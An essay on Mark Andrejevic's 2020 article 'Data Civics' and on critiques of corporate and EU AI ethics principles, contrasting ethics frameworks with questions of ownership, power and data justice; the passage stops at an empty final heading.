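# Mark Andrejevic's "Data Civics" and the critique of AI ethics principles

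## The article and the ethics principles it answers

"Data Civics: A Response to the 'Ethical Turn'" is a 2020 article by the media scholar Mark Andrejevic in the journal *Television & New Media*. Andrejevic argues that the ethics frameworks companies and universities have drawn up for data and artificial intelligence (AI) sidestep questions of power and ownership. He proposes a civic and political approach to automated systems, which he calls data civics. The "ethical turn" of his title is the spread, from about 2016, of ethics principles, boards and courses as the response to harms from data and AI. The full text was not available, so this account of his position rests on the article's central claim and his other writings.

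Andrejevic is a professor at Monash University in Australia, where he studies online monitoring and data mining. His profile there lists a fellowship, from 2010 to 2014, on public attitudes to the collection of personal information online. It led to a book, eleven articles and chapters, and a report on Australians' views of privacy that the federal Privacy Commissioner launched. He also belongs to ADM+S, a research centre on automated decisions, whose profile *Mark Andrejevic* mentions four monographs. The latest is *Automated Media*, his term for communication technologies in which computer code shapes the production, distribution and use of information. In *The Future of Critique*, an interview from four years before the article, Sylvia and Andrejevic (2016) discussed why critics should treat surveillance as a matter of power as well as privacy.

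Andrejevic has some connection to the ethical turn himself. The ADM+S profile also lists him as a member of the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society. The US National Science Foundation formed that council, and Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, counts it among the government bodies that took up technology ethics. Dencik (2020), writing in the same journal as Andrejevic that year, also wanted a different kind of argument. *Mobilizing media studies in an age of datafication* urged media scholars to move the politics of data beyond the technology itself and to contest the terms of the debate.

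### The scandals and the response

Philosophers and engineers had discussed the ethics of computing for decades. On Green's account, the public took notice in the second half of the 2010s, as stories of harm accumulated. In 2016 ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in American criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. The finding set off a long dispute over what counts as bias. During that year's presidential election, large numbers of invented news stories spread on social media.

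Two scandals in 2018 did the most to turn unease into a crisis. In one, the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested information from more than 50 million people's Facebook profiles, without their knowledge, to target advertisements for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The figure later rose to 87 million. Facebook knew about the harvesting by 2015 but had not told its users.

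The other scandal concerned Project Maven, under which Google was building software for the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018 to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

Many people in the industry and in universities blamed these troubles on inattention to ethics. They said that engineers had too little training in ethical reasoning and that engineering practice had too few principles. This diagnosis implies that courses and codes will fix the problem, but it fits the two scandals of 2018 rather badly. Cambridge Analytica got its data by exploiting Facebook's loose privacy policy, and Google's management chose to sign the Project Maven contract. Better-trained engineers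 might have objected sooner in both cases, but they didn't have the authority to make either decision.

Companies, universities and governments took up technology ethics quickly. Green describes published principles at Microsoft, Google and IBM, and ethics teams or advisory boards at Microsoft, Google, Facebook, the AI laboratory DeepMind and Axon, which makes police technology. In 2016 Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition meant to shape good practice. Google and the consultancy Accenture began selling ethics advice to other firms. In November 2017 the information scientist Casey Fiesler opened to the public a spreadsheet of university courses on technology ethics, which soon held more than 200 entries. Two academic conferences on the ethics of computing met for the first time in February 2018. Governments in Dubai, Japan and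 Mexico published their own principles, as did the US Department of Defense in 2020.

Europe differs in that its ethics initiatives multiplied alongside a binding law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. Hasselbalch (2019), in *Making sense of data ethics*, recalls sitting on a Brussels panel in January 2018 and understanding why people doubted that an ethics panel had anything left to do after years of negotiation over a law on the same subject. She argues that such initiatives complement the law and are best understood as places where interest groups negotiate over what "data ethics" will mean. She had a stake in that argument, as a member of both a Danish government committee on data ethics and the European group described below. But her reading treats power as part of the ethics debate from the start, rather than treating ethics as a neutral code.

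### Google's principles of 2018

Google published its principles on 7 June 2018, in a blog post by Pichai. Google set out seven objectives. Its AI applications should:

- be socially beneficial
- avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias
- be built and tested for safety
- be accountable to people
- incorporate privacy in their design
- uphold high standards of scientific excellence
- be available for uses that accord with the other principles

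The company then listed four kinds of technology it would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Several of these promises leave a lot to judgement. On overall harm, Google said it would still go ahead with a risky project if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Its promise about surveillance depends on norms that the post does not identify. The company also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

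Google's post described the principles as "concrete standards" that would govern research and business decisions, but it named no outside body to check compliance, no penalty for a breach and no procedure for employees or the public to complain. The commitment to be "accountable to people" meant that Google would design systems with suitable opportunities for feedback, explanation and appeal. Those features apply to products and don't give anyone a way to hold the company to its principles. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* also noted at the time that Pichai had not specified how Google or its parent company would be held accountable for conforming to the principles.

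After the petition and the resignations, Google confirmed that it would not renew the drone contract. It published the principles a few days later, so they did not end Google's involvement in Project Maven.

### The European guidelines of 2019

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) had a more public origin. In June 2018 the Commission, the executive arm of the European Union, appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from universities, companies and civil society. The group published a draft in December, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019.

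The experts worked from the general to the particular. Trustworthy AI, in their definition, is lawful, ethical and robust. From European and international human rights law they drew four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out how and why a system reached its result. From these they derived seven requirements:

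- people keep the power to decide for themselves and to oversee the system
- the system is safe, secure and reliable
- developers protect privacy and handle data with care
- transparency
- the system treats different groups fairly and is accessible to them
- society and the environment benefit
- accountability

The guidelines then list questions that developers can use to check each requirement, which most earlier codes, including Google's, do not. Under transparency, for instance, people must know when they are dealing with an AI system, and under accountability they should have access to redress when it wrongs them.

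The authorship was contentious from the start. Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members for their report *No red lines*, counted 23 experts from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including the industry's lobbying associations, against four specialists in ethics. Answering a question about the group, Breton (2022) gave the Commission's later count of the final membership as 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia and ten from civil society and public bodies. The two counts are compatible because most of the academics came from fields other than ethics.

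Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had successfully pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed from the text. He and a colleague had been assigned to define these red lines, the uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Their list included scoring citizens, automatically identifying people by their faces, and using AI systems that operate in disguise. The final document uses the words "concerns" and "tensions" instead.

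Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives a different account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She points out that the members adopted the guidelines by consensus, so no single set of interests could impose its views, and that every member had the right to publish a dissent, but none did. She adds that on the most heated issues, such as whether to mention the long-term risk of machines with general intelligence, members often did not divide by background. Klöver and Fanta themselves report that two ethicists threatened to leave if the passage on this risk stayed in, which supports her last point.

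Metzinger's account of the red lines is harder to dismiss, because consensus also lets any sizeable bloc force the removal of a phrase. But his complaint that nothing non-negotiable remains goes too far. The final text, as Smuha quotes it, states that certain fundamental rights "are absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", and that a system should not go ahead in its proposed form if no acceptable trade-off exists. It drops the list of named practices that nobody may pursue. Some of those practices remain as examples of critical concern, and a company that wants to build such a system has to decide for itself whether an absolute right rules it out.

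The guidelines were voluntary, a breach carried no legal consequence, and the checklist, finalised in July 2020, is a self-assessment tool. Smuha thinks it is a mistake to blame the experts for this, since the Commission had asked for non-binding guidance and expert groups have no power to make law. She adds that the same group later recommended, in June 2019, that the EU consider mandatory traceability, auditing and prior oversight for AI systems with a significant impact on people's lives. This recommendation is a fair answer to the suspicion of ethics washing, the use of ethics talk to deflect regulation without changing conduct, at least as far as the group's own intentions go.

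### What the documents had in common

Google and the EU group were among many organisations that issued such principles. A survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, while African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations.

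The researchers sorted the documents' contents under eleven values. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Only these five appeared in more than half of the documents. Sustainability appeared in 14 and solidarity in six.

The documents agreed less than the counts suggest. Those that endorsed transparency differed over whether an organisation should disclose its source code, its use of data, the limits of its system or its investments. Many referred to "responsible AI", but they differed over whether the developer, the designer, an institution or the whole industry was responsible. To achieve transparency, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while private companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Some of the aims also conflict. Jobin and colleagues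 note that collecting larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias but is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data.

Ownership and control are not among the eleven values. They appear only marginally, in a call to minimise concentrations of power, which the researchers classified under beneficence, and in calls to pay more attention to who benefits from AI. This gives modest support to Andrejevic's claim that ethics frameworks sidestep such matters, because a survey that sorts texts by ethical value tends to miss passages on ownership written in other terms. The 84 documents also include reports by the AI Now Institute, a research centre on the social effects of AI, and a list of principles from an international federation of trade unions, so they are by no means all corporate.

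### Three questions about a hiring filter

An ordinary example is a hiring filter, a program that reads job applications, scores each one and passes only those with the highest scores to a human recruiter.

One question is whether the filter is accurate and fair. Someone with the right data can check whether high scorers go on to do the job well, and whether the filter rejects, for example, qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Another question is whether its makers acted well, which includes whether they looked into where their training data came from, told applicants that software would score them, and fixed the faults that testers reported. Codes of conduct and ethics courses are aimed at this second question. A third set of questions is structural, concerning ownership, control and purpose rather than how well the system behaves: who owns the filter, who decides whether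 an employer uses it, and for what purpose.

Even if the filter passes every test of fairness and its engineers behaved impeccably, the vendor still owns it and may sell it to most of the large employers in a city. An applicant who scores low with one of them would then score low with nearly all. The employers bought the filter to spend less on recruiters, and the applicants, who are harmed by its mistakes, had no part in the decision. Making the filter more accurate would change none of this. The questions sometimes overlap, because an outsider can test the filter for bias only if its owner gives them access, so even a technical answer may depend on a decision about control.

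Most of Google's seven objectives concern how a system behaves or how its makers conduct themselves. Its four refusals address what a system is for, and so the structural question, but Google decides what they cover. The European experts went somewhat further. They asked developers to involve the people a system affects and accepted that some systems should not go ahead, although the developer fills in the checklist. Google's employees had raised a structural question most plainly in the spring of 2018, with the slogan "Google should not be in the business of war", which Green quotes. Lowering the drone program's error rate would not have met that objection. Google let the contract lapse and ruled out weapons, but it kept the decision about future military work for itself.

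## Andrejevic's case for politics over ethics

Andrejevic was asking who controls digital systems, and for what ends, several years before companies began writing AI principles. At that time he criticized the debate about online privacy, and that criticism is the best guide to his later criticism of ethics.

### Privacy as a stand-in

*Surveillance and Alienation in the Online Economy* (Andrejevic, 2011) begins with a parable about a road. A community hears that a new kind of roadway would greatly improve its commerce and social life, and that a private company could run it most efficiently. The company will do so only if it can tag everyone who uses the road, record what they do and use the records to manipulate them. Andrejevic supposes that people would worry about their privacy, but would also ask why a company should set the terms of access and keep the benefits of the tracking. They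 might even ask whether they could have the road without the tracking.

Andrejevic argues that the internet followed the same course as the road, but without the public discussion. It began as a publicly funded network, businesses took it over, and the argument that followed was mostly about privacy. He says debates about privacy therefore "stand in for" a discussion of who controls the information infrastructure and for what ends, which he calls a "logic of deflection".

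Andrejevic traces the companies' power over data to ownership. A firm that builds the software to capture data claims the data as its own because it did the work of collecting them, although the people they describe have little say in how they are used. A privacy setting may limit what the firm learns about one person, but the firm still runs the platform and can change it overnight, as Facebook often did to bring in more activity and more data. Privacy protections also don't address all of the harm. Marketers run continual randomised experiments on users to learn what makes them buy. Someone without access to the database can hardly work out why a lender turned them down or why an advertisement reached them at a weak moment.

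Andrejevic calls this exploitation, which he defines as the extraction of unpaid, coerced and alienated labour. Users are not paid for the data they generate, and he thinks their labour is alienated because companies use those data to manage them. Coercion is harder to show, and he admits that nobody in 2011 needed a Facebook account to survive. But he argues that background conditions can be coercive, as when people need a privately owned network to earn a living. The charge of exploitation therefore depends on how hard a service is to avoid, and it fits a hiring filter much better than a social network that people join for fun.

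In his 2016 interview with Sylvia, Andrejevic gives another reason for preferring the language of power. He says that privacy individualises because it belongs to one person or another, and he can't see what collective privacy would be. Talking about power lets people ask which groups lose out and whether those groups share an interest in fighting back. He also complains that the law tends to treat privacy as personal property, which makes it hard to win legal recognition for a harm that involves no loss of money or reputation.

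Andrejevic makes the same kind of argument against ethics frameworks. People are uneasy about a technology that somebody else owns. Experts turn the unease into questions about conduct, such as whether the owner obtained consent or tested for bias, which the owner can answer without giving up ownership. Google's behaviour in 2018 fits this well, since its employees objected to the business of war and its management replied with a list of principles. But Andrejevic doesn't show that discussing privacy or ethics keeps people from discussing ownership. The people in his parable worry about both, and in 2011 he asked only that critics supplement the argument about privacy with one about power.

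### What automation adds

In *Automated Media*, Andrejevic (2020) gives a reason to think the matter has become more urgent. He describes a "cascading logic" in which automated data collection leads to automated processing and then to automated decisions, in large part because of the volume of data. For example, an employer that takes applications online may receive more than its staff can read, so it buys a hiring filter. It is then a small step to let the filter send the rejections too.

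*Automated media*, Svensson's (2020) review of the book, highlights three tendencies that Andrejevic finds in such systems. Pre-emption means predicting what people will do and acting before they do it. Operationalism means treating a pattern as enough to act on, even if nobody can explain it. Environmentality, a term from the philosopher Michel Foucault, means governing people by changing their surroundings rather than persuading them or shaping their character.

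Andrejevic also writes about "framelessness", the fantasy of recording the whole world from no particular point of view. Matthews (2022), in *Review of Mark Andrejevic (2020). Automated Media*, quotes Andrejevic's objection that a map as large as its territory is like a story that tells everything at once, and so is not a story.

These tendencies are political because each removes an occasion for argument. Police who rely on software to predict when and where a crime is likely don't have to ask why people commit crimes there, or consider whether inequality is a cause.

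Andrejevic thinks people get worse at such arguments over time, which he calls "social deskilling". Just as factories moved physical labour onto machines, automated media take over social tasks such as choosing what to read and hearing out someone who disagrees. He has some sympathy with the worry about filter bubbles, in which people see only what they already agree with. But he doubts that better information would be enough, because people also need the habit of taking others' concerns seriously, and that takes practice. This may be why he wants a *civics* of data, since citizens can hardly take charge of automated systems if those systems have already taken away their practice in judging.

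In a passage that Matthews quotes, Andrejevic warns that once everything runs on platforms, whoever owns them will be in charge of everything. One of his examples is a city that lets companies fit its streets with sensors. The companies then own the record of what happens on those public streets. He does not expect cheaper computers to spread this power. He told Sylvia that by the time everybody can process today's large datasets, the companies that control the infrastructure will have moved on to larger ones.

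Andrejevic worries about both private ownership and automation, which call for different remedies. Public ownership might fix the first problem but not the second, since a city council with its own hiring filter would still reject people whom nobody had met. When Sylvia reminded him that he had written in an earlier book, *Infoglut*, that control of the infrastructure would not be enough, he called what to do instead "the key question" and an ongoing project. His provisional answer was that people should not rank correlations above causes or give up on narrative. This is sensible advice, but it offers little guidance on policy.

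### What an accuracy rule would fix

In *More than a few bad apps*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Sadowski and Andrejevic (2020) call ethics frameworks "futile" as a response to AI's social problems until people confront the political structure of AI applications. This implies that ethics frameworks could be useful later but achieve nothing in the meantime, which goes well beyond Andrejevic's position in 2011.

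Jill Walker Rettberg, who had reviewed *Automated Media*, pointed out that software sold as emotion detection does not measure actual emotion. In *A Response to Jill Walker Rettberg* (2020), posted on his blog, Andrejevic agreed but replied that for some purposes this makes no difference.

Suppose 2% of all shoppers buy a product after seeing an advertisement for it, but 4% of those whose faces the software labels "sad" do. The advertiser can double its sales per advertisement by targeting the "sad" shoppers, even if most of them are only tired. It needs only a reliable correlation between a facial expression and a purchase. Andrejevic calls the emotional state a "vanishing mediator" because it links the expression to the purchase and is then no longer needed.

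A rule requiring emotion detectors to be accurate would help a job applicant whom the software wrongly marks as hostile, because the employer acts on what the label means. But the advertiser could comply by renaming its "sad" shoppers "group 14" and changing nothing else. It could also buy a more accurate detector and use it to sell things to people who really are sad.

A rule requiring consent would do more. The company could not scan shoppers who refused, and if enough of them refused, it might lack the data to find the pattern at all. The rule's effect depends largely on whether people can refuse without losing the service, and, as with the road, the company sets the terms of access. The company could also keep timing its advertisements to the moods of everyone who agreed. To stop that, someone has to prohibit using the data for that purpose. A legislature could do this, but so could a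 company's ethics code, if the company meant to follow it.

So "futile" is about right for accuracy rules in advertising, wrong for accuracy rules in hiring, and too strong for consent. The example also works only if the correlation holds. In 2011 Andrejevic argued that it hardly matters whether targeted marketing works, because companies have built the online economy on the bet that it will. This is true of the surveillance, which goes on either way, but not of the manipulation, because a worthless correlation gives an advertiser no power over anybody.

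Andrejevic returned to the question of purpose in December 2020 in *Springs of Action*, a post about Louise Amoore's book *Cloud Ethics*. The title comes from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who argued in a BBC discussion with Alan Turing that a machine would need something like appetites before it could vary its attention as people do. Amoore uses the phrase for the moment when a surgeon and a surgical robot arrive at the best incision. Andrejevic objects that this leaves out what made them look for an incision in the first place. The objection is a fairly technical one about theories of desire, but here too he asks what somebody wanted before asking how well the machine performed.

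### Two senses of bias

Rettberg made a larger complaint in her review for the journal *Convergence*. According to Matthews, she objected that the book passes over a well-established literature on how supposedly objective data and AI systems produce biased outcomes. Andrejevic says she also faulted him for neglecting feminist and intersectional theory and for failing to see that total knowledge is a fantasy.

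In his *Response* Andrejevic says that she conflated two meanings of "bias". One is discrimination, as when a system disadvantages a particular group. The other, from the communication theorist Harold Innis, is a bias of the medium itself: choosing to use a technology favours certain ways of doing things, whoever the users are. Markets, for example, are biased towards kinds of value that people can put a number on. If a market also discriminates, ending the discrimination would not remove this bias. Andrejevic's book is mainly about the bias of the medium, though he calls the work on discrimination crucially important.

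The distinction is sound and explains much of Andrejevic's impatience with ethics frameworks. Engineers can remove discrimination from a hiring filter and still leave employers in the habit of judging people by score. He also has the stronger argument in the exchange on total knowledge, since he can quote his book, which describes the attempt to capture everything as heading in "logically impossible directions". He is interested in what happens when people act on that fantasy, even though it is impossible to achieve.

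His answer on feminist theory is weaker. He points out that his final chapter relies heavily on the philosopher Alenka Zupančič, but one theorist can't replace a body of research on who gets hurt. He concedes that there is room to say more about how the two kinds of bias connect. They are quite closely connected, because institutions often try out automated systems on the people with the least say over whether to automate.

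His newest book continues this argument. In *Facial Recognition in Everyday Life*, Andrejevic, O'Malley and colleagues (2027) observe that critics have concentrated on bias and accuracy, and they focus instead on how the technology affects anonymity in public places. They use "social recession" to describe the steady replacement of interactions between people with interactions between people and machines. Greater accuracy would not resolve the concern about anonymity, because a camera that recognises everyone correctly is better at ending anonymity than one that makes mistakes.

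### Does the cascade have to happen?

Svensson doubts that it does. He can't tell whether *Automated Media* is a warning or a description, and if it is a description, he wants more evidence. The technology in the book always seems to work perfectly, and people seem unable to do anything about it. The idea of a cascade reminds him of the anti-drug campaigns of his schooldays, in which one puff of marijuana led to heroin. In his own research on newsrooms, he found that negotiation and deliberation were central when tasks passed from journalists to software, though he admits that journalism may not be typical.

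This objection is the most damaging, because the argument about social deskilling needs evidence that people stop deliberating. Andrejevic can fairly say that he is describing "tendencies and trajectories", a phrase he quotes from the book in response to Rettberg. But a tendency that newsrooms can resist is weaker than a cascade, and he would need to specify where it prevails.

His later work softens the argument somewhat. In 2024 he applied it to government in a chapter written with Georgia van Toorn, Christopher O'Neill and Maitreya Shah for *Keywords of the Datafied State*, a collection that Jenna Burrell, Ranjit Singh and Patrick Davison edited for the research institute Data & Society. The four authors repeat that automation leads to more automation, but they warn against exaggerating technology's power to "entirely eviscerate politics" and point to people who are fighting back. The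 Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People, for instance, was starting legal proceedings against Britain's benefits department over possible bias in a fraud-detection algorithm.

The chapter has better evidence than the book seems to have. Van Toorn and colleagues describe a loop in predictive policing in which software marks a neighbourhood as high-risk, the police send more officers there, the officers make more arrests, and the arrests appear to prove the software right. In welfare, they see governments moving from pooling everyone's risks towards distributing help by individual risk profile.

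Shah's own experience is the hardest case for both sides. He is blind and could not enrol in Aadhaar, India's digital identity programme, because the equipment failed to recognise his iris. He then struggled to get access to money, health care and government services. Migrant labourers and rural communities lost food grants when Aadhaar failed to authenticate their fingerprints. These were errors, and a better scanner would have helped Shah a great deal, which is a problem for anyone who calls technical remedies futile. But a failed scan could do so much damage only because the government had made so many services depend on it. An official with the power to accept other proof of identity would have helped Shah just as much.

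Aadhaar is also a state programme, so it counts against any simple preference for public ownership. Van Toorn and colleagues seem aware of this, since they want technology to serve the collective good rather than state or corporate interests.

### What he would put in its place

Andrejevic is much clearer about what is wrong than about what to build. He comes closest to a proposal in the 2016 interview, where he tells Sylvia that public and non-profit infrastructure suits the internet well. His models are the BBC and National Public Radio in the United States. Because the public supports them, they don't have to fund themselves by collecting data or charging for copies that cost almost nothing to make. He calls Facebook "breathtakingly inefficient" by comparison, because it runs an enormous data operation to support a fairly basic service. He would like universities to support academic publishing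 in a similar way.

Matthews finds no way forward in *Automated Media* except a total rethink of media systems. He adds his own call for a democratic conversation about what people should hand over to algorithms.

Andrejevic later worked with Zala Volcic and other colleagues at Monash to design a survey on civic life, which a polling company conducted with 2,046 Australians in November 2024. According to Essential Research's *Mapping civic disposition, media use and affective polarisation* (2024), respondents answered 18 questions on topics such as trust, civic identity and political engagement, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then added up each person's answers and ranked people by their totals.

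The results give his proposal some support. According to Monash University's *Monash study maps civic values, media use and affective polarisation*, almost 60 per cent of people who got their news mainly from social media scored in the bottom half, while 67 per cent of those who relied on non-commercial radio scored in the top half. But the share in the bottom half was even higher among commercial television's audience, at 63 per cent, and commercial television doesn't depend on algorithms to reach viewers. This suggests that commercial funding may matter more than automation, which supports his argument about ownership but lends little support to his argument about deskilling.

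Other findings complicate this result. Essential Research found that 22 per cent of people with high civic scores used social media for three hours or more a day, against 17 per cent of those with low scores. Adults under 35 were more likely than older people to score high, although over half of them relied mainly on social media for news. People with low scores were not more hostile to opposing parties. One of the 18 questions also asked whether people trusted the mainstream media, which slightly favours newspaper readers. The survey can't establish causation, and Monash acknowledges that platforms may lower civic values or may simply cater to people who already hold them weakly.

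Andrejevic's recent practical work is more modest than his theory. His Monash University profile says he regards rules on commercial and government access to personal information as increasingly important, and lists a 2025 article called "No Media literacy without civic literacy". In *2025 Australian Election Advertising on Social Media*, Angus, Andrejevic and colleagues (2026) studied political advertisements on platforms. They found that misleading claims flourished, and made five recommendations for greater transparency and better online election advertising. Transparency is also the most common value in AI ethics principles, so Andrejevic's practical demands are rather closer to the ethicists' than the word "futile" suggests.

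None of these proposals would help a city decide what to do about a hiring filter. Listeners can choose between a public broadcaster and a commercial competitor, but job applicants don't choose the software that scores their applications. Somebody would have to decide whether employers may use it, and Andrejevic doesn't say who should vote on that or whether applicants should have a veto. Without a veto, a majority of voters who never expect to be scored might well approve the filter.

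## Other critics and the defenders of AI ethics

Many other scholars distrust ethics frameworks but disagree about what should replace them, while some philosophers defend ethics against its critics. Most of these scholars and philosophers developed their arguments without referring to Andrejevic.

### Principles that nobody has to follow

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, makes the bluntest case against published principles. He calls them meaningless, isolated and toothless.

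He argues that the principles are meaningless because people can endorse them without agreeing on anything. A set of principles from Montreal, for example, calls on developers to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. Computing helps people communicate and trade, but its carbon emissions harm other creatures, and the principle doesn't help a developer weigh the benefit against the harm. Even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. A company can therefore decide on a product first and then define its values to fit.

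The principles are isolated because the industry, and the universities that train its engineers, otherwise give little attention to ethics. Munn cites a survey of more than 200 women with long careers in Silicon Valley, in which 60 per cent reported unwanted sexual advances. He also cites computing courses that leave ethics to the last few sessions. He doubts that a code about one product can do much in such a setting. The principles are also toothless, because nobody is penalised for ignoring them.

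He has some evidence that codes don't change behaviour. In one experiment, researchers told software developers and students to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and found no discernible difference between them and a control group. In another study, AI developers at five companies all said that ethics was important but that their development work took no account of it. Neither study tested a code that carried penalties, so the results count only against principles that carry none.

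Munn goes further and calls the principles dangerous, because they take money and expertise away from better work and give companies a way to put off regulation. He wants developers to consult the people who bear the harms of AI, such as migrants and children, and to take account of historical inequality. He also suggests narrower, technical measures. Developers can write a datasheet, which records where a dataset came from and what its limits are, or a model card, which reports how well a model performs for different groups of people. They can also audit a system at each stage of its development. He wants these measures backed by lawsuits, fines and bans.

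The claim about diverted resources is the weakest part of Munn's case. Green lists datasheets and model cards among the tools that ethics teams at Microsoft and Google produced. The auditing procedure that Munn recommends has developers check their work against their organisation's principles, so it requires principles. He gives no estimate of what the codes cost, and his own examples suggest that ethics and auditing often involve the same people.

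Munn agrees with Andrejevic that talk of ethics distracts people from concentrated power. But one of Munn's remedies is accuracy, which Andrejevic thinks often misses the point. Munn's remedies would do more for an applicant whom a hiring filter rejected wrongly than for one it rejected accurately. The wrongly rejected applicant would get an audit, somebody to hold responsible, and perhaps a fine. Munn accepts, though, that redress can mean halting a system altogether.

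### Are the critics judging the wrong thing?

In the 2025 paper *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti cites Munn's criticisms as an example of judging one kind of AI ethics by the aims of another. People who work on what Ratti calls ethics *and* AI compare what a system does and what it is for with values a society already holds. Those who work on ethics *in* AI build such values into the data and code. Those who work on ethics *of* AI study how a system and the place where people use it change each other.

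Most published principles belong to ethics and AI. It is reasonable to demand exact instructions from an engineer who proposes a way to code fairness into a hiring filter, but Ratti thinks it is unreasonable to demand them from someone drafting general principles. People weigh principles instead of obeying them like rules. He compares principles to a constitution, which gives general direction and leaves communities to work out the standards for particular cases.

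This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, since nobody should expect the word "fairness" to settle which error rates an employer must equalise. But it does little to answer the complaint that the principles lack enforcement. A constitution constrains a government largely because courts can strike down its actions, whereas the "community" that interprets a company's own principles is the company. Ratti acknowledges that ethicists inside companies find it hard to persuade colleagues to accept a constraint that would reduce profit.

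He traces the approach to the Belmont Report of 1978, in which an American national commission set out principles for research on human subjects. He says the principles gave people something to agree on even when they disagreed about how to apply them. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who worked on that commission, remembered nearly the opposite. Van Maanen (2022) recounts in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* that they found commissioners with very different beliefs usually agreed about what to do in a specific case, and began to disagree when they turned to moral theory.

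### Making ethics political

Van Maanen takes this as a reason to start from cases. He thinks the habit of starting from principles may help explain why companies can misuse ethics so easily. The usual ethical question, "What should I do?", assumes that the person asking is free to choose and that the choice will make a difference. But if a critic persuaded Amazon that its Echo speakers do too much environmental damage, and Amazon changed its business model, Google or another company would take its place.

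Van Maanen replaces the ethical question with three adapted from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss. Who does what to whom, and for whose benefit? When is the right moment to act? What makes the present arrangement seem legitimate? He adds a fourth question of his own, about whom to involve in answering them. Asking these questions about a hiring filter would soon lead to ownership and control, where Andrejevic would start. But van Maanen insists on close study of how people use a particular technology, and Svensson found too little of that in *Automated Media*.

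Van Maanen would also stop calling this work ethics. He suggests that calling it "politics" would make the work harder for companies to use in public relations and would invite in people with no background in philosophy. The first reason is weaker than the second, because companies are used to politics, and he says he has not studied their lobbying in any depth.

Green is more interested in who controls the label than in the label itself. In his account, hardly anyone opposes ethical technology, so people fight over what counts as ethical and who gets to define it. He borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw between two views of American anti-discrimination law. The expansive view aims to end the oppression of Black people, while the restrictive view aims only to end discrimination explicitly based on race. Supporters of "tech ethics" can differ just as widely about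 what they want.

He expects the companies' restrictive version to win. Companies fund the conferences and the research, which strengthens the critics willing to work with them. They also prefer demands they can meet with a product, such as a fairness toolkit, which is much easier to supply than a different business model.

Green compares the removal of the red lines from the European guidelines to a meeting in the 1970s at Asilomar, California, held by biologists who feared public control of genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the participants defined what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could discuss. The comparison works for the narrowing of the agenda but less well for the motive, because the biologists called their own meeting, while the European experts answered to the Commission.

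Green and Andrejevic largely agree on all this. Green says that companies focus attention on engineers and biased algorithms to divert it from questions of power and profit, and he credits organised workers and outside pressure with many of the actual improvements. But he distinguishes ethics as a form of inquiry from "tech ethics" as companies practise it.

### Justice in place of ethics

Dencik, in her 2020 essay in *Television & New Media*, argued that an "ethics" agenda, largely from the technology industry, had co-opted worries about inequality and harm that called for a political response. She objected to what she called micro-ethics, which concentrates on the individual practitioner and requires no sacrifice from the company. Her advice was to "decentre" data by starting with the people who live and work with a system and the history of the institution that uses it.

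Dencik drew on Andrejevic's earlier work on pre-emption, but her advice differs from his. He asks what automation does to social life, whoever is using it. Dencik would begin by asking who has had trouble finding work in a city, and why. She might conclude that the hiring filter was a fairly small part of the problem.

She favours data justice, which means judging data systems by their part in wider inequality and domination. Five years later she thought much the same thing had happened to justice as to ethics. *'Rescuing' data justice?* (Dencik, 2025) describes how European governments, companies and campaigners took up the idea and turned it into individual rights and corrections to the market. Data protection law gives each person claims over their own data. Engineers made justice into a measure of fairness. Trade unions asked for workers' data rights. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by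 risk and provides for impact assessments and bias checks, which she thinks also help to legitimise a European market in AI.

Her account raises a problem for van Maanen's proposal. If companies and governments could absorb "justice", a word with a long radical history, it is hard to see why they couldn't absorb "politics" too. She may also underrate individual rights. She mentions that Dutch campaigners won a court case on human rights grounds against SyRI, a data system used in welfare. That case challenged the whole system rather than one person's treatment.

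Dencik wants to rescue data justice by making it collective. She relies partly on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that data are about relations between people and so affect whole populations. In hiring, for example, a successful employee who lets a vendor study her career may help its filter to reject a stranger who resembles her less, without the stranger's consent. The rules therefore have to balance the interests of groups, and Viljoen thinks that requires governing data democratically. Her argument is a reasonable answer to Andrejevic, who told Sylvia that he couldn't see what collective privacy would be.

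She also cites his 2014 article on the division between people who can collect and use data and people who are subject to it. But she is more specific than he is about institutions. According to research that Dencik cites, workplaces with works councils, or with laws that give employees a share in decisions, as in Germany and Sweden, are much better equipped to deal with data systems. Some unions are therefore shifting effort from data rights to organising. This is progress on the question of who should decide, although a works council represents people who already have jobs and not the applicants whom a filter turns away.

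### Does misuse discredit ethics?

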